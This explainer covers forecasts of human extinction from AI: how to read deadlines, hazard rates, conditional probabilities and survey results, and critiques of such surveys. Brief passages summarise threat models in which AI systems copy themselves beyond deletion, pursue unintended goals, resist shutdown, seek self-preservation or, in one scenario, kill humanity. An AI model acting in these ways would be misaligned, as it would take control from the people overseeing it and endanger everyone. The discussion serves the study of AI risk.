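# Forecasting human extinction from AI by near dates, and what to conclude when the dates pass

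## What a forecast of extinction by a given date says

Forecasts of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of how likely AI is to kill all people, or nearly all, by a stated date. Researchers have collected them through surveys and forecasting tournaments, and some people who work on AI have published their own, for dates as near as 2030. Forecasters mainly fear that developers will build systems that outperform people at almost everything, pursue goals nobody intended and resist attempts to stop them. Some also worry that people will use powerful AI to make weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that some experts find a loss of control over AI implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how bad it could be.

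A forecast of extinction by a given date includes an event, a deadline and a probability, and often a condition. People who repeat such forecasts tend to keep the probability and the year but describe the event and any condition vaguely.

### The event

The mildest event in these forecasts is a catastrophe, and its threshold differs from study to study. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 forecasters in 2022, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, according to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. For comparison, Hadshar lists an estimate by the researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that concerns the death of a billion people. Suppose terrorists use AI to design a virus, the pandemic kills 15% of humanity in two years, and the survivors rebuild. The tournament would count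 this as a catastrophe, but people would have directed the AI throughout and humanity would still have a future.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It is distinct from catastrophe because it need not involve mass death. For example, AI systems could copy themselves onto computers around the world faster than anyone could delete them, but do little else. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), offers computer viruses as a comparison, since they have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), even permanent loss of control does not always lead to catastrophe or extinction. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss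 of Control Playbook*, compared definitions from laws, reports and research papers and found no agreement. They proposed three grades: "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control, and a "strict" form, which is the only one that includes extinction.

An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a definition that *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) adopts from the philosopher Toby Ord. Extinction qualifies, and so does a future in which billions of people live healthy, prosperous lives but AI systems make every important decision and people have no realistic way to take the power back. The concept's boundaries are unclear, and *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys several rival definitions, including a loss of potential and a loss of expected value. Carlsmith notes that under the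 expected-value definition, merely learning bad news, such as that the universe is much smaller than people thought, could count as an existential catastrophe.

Permanence is also hard to establish in practice. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that a society's failure to recover by some date does not prove that it never will. People alive on the day of a deadline therefore know that humanity is not extinct, but they may be unable to tell whether an existential catastrophe has happened.

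Extinction is the strictest of these events. Sienicki and Sienicki define it as no living member of *Homo sapiens* remaining. The tournament defined it as fewer than 5,000 survivors, so a world with 3,000 people left in bunkers and on remote islands would count as extinction under the tournament's definition but not the first. The looser definition is more useful for forecasting, since few people would want a forecast's outcome to depend on whether a small group survived in bunkers.

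In public discussion, people often skip these distinctions and use p(doom), an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes it as a subjective estimate with no standard method. Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of control over society. Many p(doom) estimates have no date, so there is no deadline at which to check them.

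### Deadlines, cumulative probability and hazard rates

The deadline is the date by which the event must happen to count. The probability given with it is normally cumulative, meaning that it is the chance of the event happening at any time up to the deadline. "10% by 2036" therefore covers every year from now until 2036, and a consistent forecaster never gives a later deadline a lower probability than an earlier one. Long-run risk is the cumulative probability up to a distant date, usually 2100.

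The hazard rate is the probability that the event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. To get through ten years humanity must get through each of them, so the yearly chances of survival multiply. With the same hazard rate *h* every year, the chance of surviving all ten is (1 − *h*)^10. A cumulative risk of 10% makes that 0.9, and so

*h* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105,

or about 1.05% a year. Plain division gives 1%, which is close because the risk is small. For large risks the shortcut fails: 50% over four years works out at 15.9% a year, not 12.5%.

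Some authors instead treat risk as a continuous hazard rate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a hazard of 0.01 a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year. The probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. In general, a total hazard of *H* gives a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*).

The hazard rate need not stay level, and for the question of what to conclude when a date passes, its shape matters as much as its total. Here are two ways to spread the same 10%:

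| | Steady risk | Late risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate, years 1 to 7 | 1.05% | 0.2% |
| Hazard rate, years 8 to 10 | 1.05% | 3% |
| Cumulative probability after 7 years | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Cumulative probability after 10 years | 10% | 10% |
| Risk still ahead for those alive after year 7 | 3.1% | 8.7% |

Two forecasters could hold these views and publish the same number. Seven years later, one would think that most of the danger had passed, and the other would think that it had barely begun.

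Gan's model gives a reason to expect the risk to come late. It separates state hazard, which builds up for as long as an AI system of a given capability exists, from step hazard, which comes with each advance to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows. In the model, more capable systems are more dangerous and also speed up the research that produces their successors. If development runs at full speed, capability therefore rises slowly at first and quickly at the end, and the hazard is concentrated at the end unless safety research keeps pace.

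When a forecaster gives answers for several deadlines, the answers partly show how they expect the risk to change over time. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calculates yearly rates from the tournament's forecasts of major pandemics by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The same arithmetic applies to extinction from AI. The median answers of the tournament's superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, imply a risk that rises from roughly 0.0015% a year between 2030 and 2050 to roughly 0.007% a year after that.

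### Predictions, probabilities, scenarios and warnings

Members of the protest group Stop AI have carried posters with the words "AI will kill us all". This is a prediction that extinction will happen, so if it included a date, human survival past that date would prove it false. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, compares the posters with a probability given by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance thinks survival is nine times as likely, so they expect survival. Survival may still count somewhat against their estimate, but it cannot refute it.

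Scenarios are harder to classify. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a detailed story of the coming years, which they call "one of many possible futures". In its "race" ending, a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, kills humanity in 2030; its "slowdown" ending is more hopeful. Because both endings cannot come true, the scenario as a whole does not predict extinction. But Kokotajlo and colleagues also call it their best guess and say they aimed for predictive accuracy, so critics can fairly treat it as more than an illustration. Kaveh (2026) does so in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, arguing that nobody could move the necessary material around the world that fast or prepare a worldwide attack unnoticed. If Kaveh is right, extinction by 2030 is less likely by many routes, not only the one in the story. If events merely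 differed from the story's details, that would lower the probability of extinction much less, because a story with many details is always less likely than the general outcome it illustrates.

Some warnings give neither a probability nor a deadline. Several hundred researchers and developers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". A signatory might have thought the risk was 1% or 60%, and the end of a given year cannot prove the statement wrong.

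Forecasts of extinction differ from forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, although the press often confuses the two. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without it. Someone could accept that date and still think extinction very unlikely, for instance because they expect the system to do what its developers want.

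The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists articles that misreported the forecast, including one headlined "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". The 2027 date was for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, not extinction. It was also only the modal year, the single most likely one. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, and it can fall well after the mode. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and the rest later. The mode is 2027, the median falls in 2029, and the forecaster is 80% sure that AGI will not arrive in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 before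 the scenario came out, but the team kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying.

### Conditional and unconditional probabilities

A conditional probability is the chance of an event on the assumption that something else is true. "Extinction by 2036 given superintelligence by then" is conditional; "extinction by 2036" is not. With *S* for the arrival of superintelligence by that date and a vertical bar for "given", the two connect like this:

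P(extinction) = P(*S*) × P(extinction | *S*) + P(no *S*) × P(extinction | no *S*)

Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving by 2036, and extinction by 2036 a 20% chance if it does and almost none if it doesn't. The unconditional risk of extinction by 2036 is then 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%. A colleague who agrees about the danger but thinks superintelligence is 90% likely by then gets 18%. The ten-point difference comes entirely from their views on when superintelligence will arrive.

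In a follow-up survey to the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070, although Hadshar cautions that the two questions defined extinction slightly differently. Carlsmith built an estimate from six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones. The first is that by 2070 people can build AI systems able to plan and to seek power, the second is that they will have strong incentives to build them, and the last is an existential catastrophe. The probabilities of the first four multiply to about 14% and those of all six to about 5%, a final estimate that Carlsmith later raised to over 10%. Such an estimate covers only one route to catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki give the general rule that a forecaster must add the risk of reaching an outcome through a given disaster to the risk of reaching it without that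 disaster.

News coverage also often leaves out a forecast's conditions. In November 2026 Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems for serious risks, gave roughly even odds that humanity "is destroyed or disempowered" before the end of 2030, "absent a substantial deliberate slowdown". *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the full sentence, but the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) omits the condition. Calculating the unconditional probability also requires the chance of a slowdown and the risk if one happens. If a slowdown had a 30% chance and cut the risk to 10%, the total would be 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 38%. This would still be the probability of destruction or disempowerment, not of extinction. If governments do impose a slowdown, survival to 2031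 won't show whether Jurkovic's estimate was right.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change a probability. For a hypothesis *H* and an observation *E*,

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H*) × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E*).

Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds. The odds on a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio further from 1 in either direction is stronger evidence.

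Say a customer has ordered a book and thinks there is a 20% chance that the shop lost the order. If the shop sent the book, it had a 50% chance of arriving by Wednesday. Wednesday ends and the book has not come. This was certain if the shop lost the order and 50% likely if it did not, so the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.5 = 2. The odds of a lost order double from 1:4 to 2:4, so its probability rises from 20% to 33%.

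Now suppose the shop had warned that most deliveries come on Friday, with only a 5% chance of one by Wednesday. The same empty doorstep on Wednesday now gives a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.95, about 1.05, and raises the chance of a lost order from 20% to 21%.

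## Survey estimates of catastrophe and extinction in the next few years

When researchers ask experts how likely AI is to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, the median answer is about 1% at most. The median for extinction by 2030 is far lower. Surveys have also produced figures above 20%, but those were for smaller disasters or later deadlines.

### Deaths of more than a tenth of humanity

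The newest estimates for specific dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer questions from the Forecasting Research Institute every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. In the ninth survey wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the institute also questioned superforecasters and members of the public.

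The institute asked for the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Forecasters answered once for catastrophes of any cause and once for those that AI causes directly. They also answered separately for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

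| AI kills more than 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says rapid progress increases the risk roughly fivefold. That holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold.

Both rows are conditional on a scenario, so an unconditional forecast also requires a probability for each scenario. For example, with these medians, a 30% chance of rapid progress and a 70% chance of slow progress would give 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 0.08%, or about 0.36% by 2030.

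Under rapid progress, the experts' medians imply a risk of roughly 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year after that. These rates are rough because the medians for different deadlines may come from different people. The yearly risk is not notably higher before 2030. Even assuming that AI overtakes people by then, the medians put nine-tenths of the century's risk after 2030.

The median expert estimate for a catastrophe of any cause by 2100 was 15% under rapid progress. The institute also calculated the share of the total risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. If they are right, AI's share is large partly because a war or pandemic that people would once have counted separately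 now counts as an AI catastrophe. Other experts rejected their argument and treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right.

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach 10% of humanity, and some expected a smaller one to prompt protective rules first. Governments may act before any disaster. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU restricts the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

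### Disasters on a smaller scale

In the same wave, the institute asked about a much milder event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happens, has a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough probability of 16% by 2031 for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

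Superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts about this event, although in the 2022 tournament they were far less worried than AI experts about extinction. The comparison is loose because different people took part, four years apart. But it suggests that superforecasters readily expect AI to do serious harm, and mainly doubt that the harm would grow enough to threaten all of humanity.

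Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report higher numbers for nearly the same period. Their team, led from the University of Queensland and MIT, consulted 272 experts in 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading one another's answers and reasons. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five grades of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", where nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", where governments and organizations make cost-effective efforts.

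These were the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Catastrophic harm, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

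"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities of AI systems, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or goals nobody intended. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems as a result.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. The team's summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, puts this finding first. A reader who saw only the headline could easily conclude that experts expect AI to kill a great many people by 2030.

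They may not expect that, because a harm could count as catastrophic in this study without killing anyone. Financial losses of more than $100 billion were enough, as was civilization-scale damage to something intangible, such as privacy or democratic norms. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. Five years at that rate would come to about $100 billion. Only some of those losses involve AI, but they show how a country could reach the threshold through fraud alone while its population kept growing. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it when a pilot test showed that some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

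A harm could also qualify as catastrophic by its death toll, but the threshold was one million deaths, or about one person in 8,000. COVID-19 would have passed it several times over. The 2022 tournament's threshold was 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues cite this difference when they explain why the tournament's probabilities for 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, were so much lower than theirs.

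The estimates for the 18 risks cannot be combined into a probability that at least one catastrophe happens, because the same event could count under several headings. For example, an AI system with dangerous capabilities could help somebody build a weapon. If the risks were independent, 18 chances of 10% would make at least one catastrophe 85% likely. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they warn against inferring it from their results.

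The choice of experts probably raised the estimates too. Some nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such experts may be unusually concerned, and that they are not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions.

### Extinction

The best-known dated estimates of extinction are older. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, forecasters gave the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by each of three dates. Hadshar lists the medians, along with those for the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

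| Event | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% die | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Over 10% die | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For extinction by 2030, then eight years away, the superforecasters' median is one in a million and the AI experts' is one in 5,000. The experts' median is 200 times higher for 2030, about 37 times higher for 2050 and 8 times higher for 2100, so the two groups disagreed much less, in relative terms, about the long-run risk.

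Both groups put little of their long-run risk before 2030. The AI experts put less than a hundredth of their risk up to 2100 in that period. Their medians imply a yearly risk of roughly 0.002% until 2030, 0.05% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.04% after that.

The tournament's superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 was fifty times as likely as one from AI, and extinction from nuclear weapons by then ten times as likely as extinction from AI. For extinction by 2100, they thought AI was the likelier cause, at 0.38% compared with 0.074% for nuclear weapons. The median expert across all fields gave extinction from any cause by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%, according to the organizers' announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

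The forecasters' reasons help explain why the near-term estimates were so low. Skeptics argued that advanced AI might not arrive in time, and that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little from the great effort of hunting them down. The other side answered that an AI might use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technologies nobody has thought of yet, and that it would only need to succeed once. The point about remote places is a stronger argument against extinction than against a lesser catastrophe. The superforecasters' estimates are consistent with this, since they thought the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2030 a hundred times as likely as extinction.

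The forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The superforecasters gave only about a one-in-five chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that AGI had arrived. Anyone who now expects AGI much sooner has good reason to treat their figures for 2030 and 2050 as out of date. The AI experts' forecasts also depended on whether they assumed AGI, though less than the superforecasters' did. In the follow-up survey, the experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 2% to 6% when they assumed AGI by 2070.

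None of the tournament's forecasts of AI catastrophe or extinction has resolved yet, because the earliest deadline for either is 2030. The 2024 deadline, which has passed, applied to shorter-run questions on related matters, such as how fast AI would progress.

### Distant deadlines and none

Many of the most quoted survey results give no probability for a near date. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of people who work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Answers from the 59 people who let the organizers share them ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

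The question covered permanent disempowerment as well as death, from any cause. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment a serious possibility. Another objected that disempowerment is hard to define, since most people already have limited control over their lives. Half of the respondents gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, so they may have expected much of the danger in the 2030s. But the organizers asked only about the risk by 2100, and a 25% risk by then is compatible with any risk up to 25% by 2030.

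In the largest survey to ask AI researchers for a probability of extinction, the question also had no deadline. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues. It asked some of them how likely they thought it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Press reports described the median as a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Without a deadline, a researcher who feared extinction in 2030 and one who feared it in 2400 could both have answered 5%.

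AI Impacts also asked a version of the question limited to the next 100 years, for which *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a mean of 14.4%. The deadline made surprisingly little difference. Perhaps most researchers who worry about extinction expect it within a century if it comes at all, or perhaps they answered out of general alarm and paid little attention to the date. If the second explanation is right, dividing the answer by a hundred would not give a meaningful yearly risk. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, depending on the wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

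Recent public polls are about attitudes to AI. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). A month earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Both polls also found concern about jobs, and a person can want slower development for that reason without considering extinction. Attitudes are also a poor guide to probabilities. In the LEAP survey, members of the public thought an AI disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage was about half as likely as the superforecasters did.

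The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the US national security professionals in its survey thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. This result doesn't give a probability of catastrophe, because one respondent might tolerate a 10% risk and another only 0.1%.

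In a 2023 poll of the public by the research group Rethink Priorities, 66% of respondents thought extinction from AI within ten years was "not at all likely", and 46% thought the same of extinction within fifty years. In the 2022 tournament's public sample, the median probability of extinction from AI was 0.001% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. The public's median for 2030 was between the superforecasters' and the AI experts'.

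### Which harm counts, and who answers

Most of the variation between the figures for 2030 disappears once they are sorted by the harm in question:

| Harm from AI | Respondents | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, by 2031 | LEAP experts, 2026 | about 16% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| A million deaths, $100 billion of losses or similar, from dangerous capabilities, by September 2030 | Delphi experts, 2025 | 21.5% | Saeri and colleagues |
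| Over 10% of humanity dies, by 2030 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.08% (slow progress) to 1% (rapid progress) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Over 10% of humanity dies, by 2030 | AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | Hadshar |
| Extinction, by 2030 | AI experts, 2022 | 0.02% | Hadshar |
| Extinction, by 2030 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% | Hadshar |

The LEAP experts' probability estimates fall by a factor of at least 16 when the harm grows from 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage to the deaths of a tenth of humanity. The 2022 experts' estimates fall by a further factor of about 17 when the death toll grows from a tenth of humanity to nearly all of it. Each group answered both of its questions, so the size of the harm must explain the drop.

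Estimates of the same harm also depend heavily on who is asked. At a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard University, the organizers asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event began, the average answer was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' average. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the surveys, since the organizers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges to choose from, and more than two years of AI progress lay between the two. But people who spend an evening hearing about AI and extinction are also likely to worry about it already. The summit attendees are likely to as well, because they have built careers on such risks, which skeptics rarely do. Their 25% is therefore not a reliable measure of what AI experts in general think.

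Disagreement among AI researchers themselves is harder to explain. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI professionals and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think they could always switch it off, while people in the other saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety research. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same intermediate things, such as their own survival.

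Field suggests that explaining these concepts better could change minds. The evidence is weak, because worry about AI could lead people to read about its dangers, rather than the reverse. The sample was also small, and most of its safety researchers came from a single fellowship program. However, about 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the two clusters disagree less about whether to study the risk than about how large it is.

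Another result from the tournament is evidence against the higher estimates. Participants earned rewards partly for predicting one another's answers, and those who did this best tended to give lower probabilities of extinction. Among the top fifth of AI experts at this task, the median probability of extinction by 2030 was 0.0003%, compared with 0.02% among all AI experts. But that top fifth was five people. Superforecasters also had an advantage at the task, because many of them know one another and have often discussed forecasts together. Skill at predicting a group's opinions may have little to do with skill at predicting whether AI will cause extinction.

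### Odds, percentages and anchors

The largest effect of wording on record, a 1.5-million-fold difference in the median answer, comes from the tournament's public sample. The organizers asked for the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median was 5%, or 1 in 20, when they asked for a percentage, and 1 in 30 million when they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events for comparison.

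The organizers changed two things at once, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the odds and how much from the examples. Someone who thinks of extinction as "very unlikely" and has to give a percentage will probably write a small whole number, such as 1 or 5, since few people think in thousandths of a percent. Odds make it easier to give a tiny probability, and respondents may then choose one close to the examples.

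The examples may have pulled the answers given in odds too far down. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes alone at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. The public's estimate of 1 in 30 million is more than a thousand times lower, even though it was supposed to include nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI as well.

No comparable experiment has tested experts' answers about AI. Experts think about such questions more often than the public does, so their answers may be more stable. But the effect on the public was so large that even a thousandth of it would multiply an answer by 1,500, far more than the 200-fold gap between superforecasters and AI experts on extinction by 2030.

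Experts may also be prone to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk. Four were exactly 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The AI experts' final median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, not far from most of the list. But the superforecasters had the same material and their final median was 0.38%, so the list can't have determined the answers by itself, though superforecasters may be better at resisting anchoring.

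People can also misreport answers to indirect questions. In an earlier LEAP wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to predict what panelists would say in the future, and at first reported the answers as probabilities of the outcome itself. It later corrected the report, according to the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. A prediction of what panelists will say can differ widely from the probability of the outcome. A forecaster might think that there is a 30% chance of rapid AI progress, but that if it happens, nearly every panelist will recognize it. That forecaster would have no good single answer to "What share of panelists will say that progress was rapid?", and 30% would be an odd one to give.

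### The spread of expert answers

The median does not show how widely the forecasters disagreed. The tournament's AI experts gave probabilities of extinction from AI by 2030 that spanned about ten orders of magnitude, the same ratio as between 10% and one in 100 billion. Their answers for 2100 were closer together, with all but two outliers between about one in a thousand and near certainty. Among the superforecasters, the highest answer for 2100 was 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero.

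One likely reason experts disagree more about a nearer date is that extinction by 2030 requires several unlikely things to happen quickly, and disagreements about each of them multiply. Suppose that AI must become powerful enough, turn against people, and then manage to kill them all. A forecaster who gives each step a 10% chance arrives at one in a thousand, while one who gives each step 0.1% arrives at one in a billion. They differ by a factor of 100 at each step and a million overall. A later date allows more time for each step, so the probabilities are less extreme and have less room to diverge.

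Forecasters also get no practice with such small numbers. Someone would have to make and check millions of forecasts to learn whether events given a one-in-a-million chance happen that rarely. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-range political and economic questions, where probabilities are seldom so extreme. There is little evidence that they, or anyone else, can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-ten-million risk.

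When answers are this spread out, the choice between mean and median can change the result more than new evidence would. If 28 of 29 experts said 0.02% and the last said 10%, the median would be 0.02% but the mean would be 0.36%, 18 times higher. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean was about three times the median. Saeri and colleagues publish means, while the Forecasting Research Institute publishes medians, so Saeri and colleagues' Delphi results would probably look higher even if both groups of experts held the same views. The median is less sensitive to a few extreme answers, which is a drawback if the people who gave them have better reasons than the rest.

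### Objections to asking at all

Some AI researchers think that surveys of this kind do more harm than good. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take part in its 2023 survey, but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Dietterich argues that many of the questions take the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not all researchers accept. Dietterich thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming headline.

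The objection is fair for the conditional questions, but the 5% median comes from a question about "future AI advances" in general. A respondent who thought nobody would ever build such a machine could answer zero. Merely naming extinction may still make it seem more likely, and the tournament's experiment with odds shows how easily a question can influence the answer. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it, complaining that the questions named no mechanism for extinction and left unclear what the AI could do and when. Both omissions make the answers harder to interpret, and the missing dates also make them impossible to score.

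Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should ask them. She did not want this to crowd out other concerns, which in her view add up to a case for being careful. Critics had also noted that AI Impacts takes money from effective altruism funders, who have supported campaigns about AI's existential risks. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause human extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think.

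After complaints that its earlier surveys were too small, AI Impacts recruited from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said that these venues still left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior researchers ignore such invitations, which gives junior people too much influence on the results. About one in seven of those invited took part, and nobody knows how the rest would have answered.

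For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers, without asking for probabilities. One question in the survey, which ran in June and July 2024, was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. Another 4% named the problem of aligning or controlling AI, which overlaps with existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly think of AI as a normal technology. They criticize AI Impacts for treating researchers as people with privileged knowledge of the future, and argue that its probabilities reveal little about how uncertain or diverse researchers' views are.

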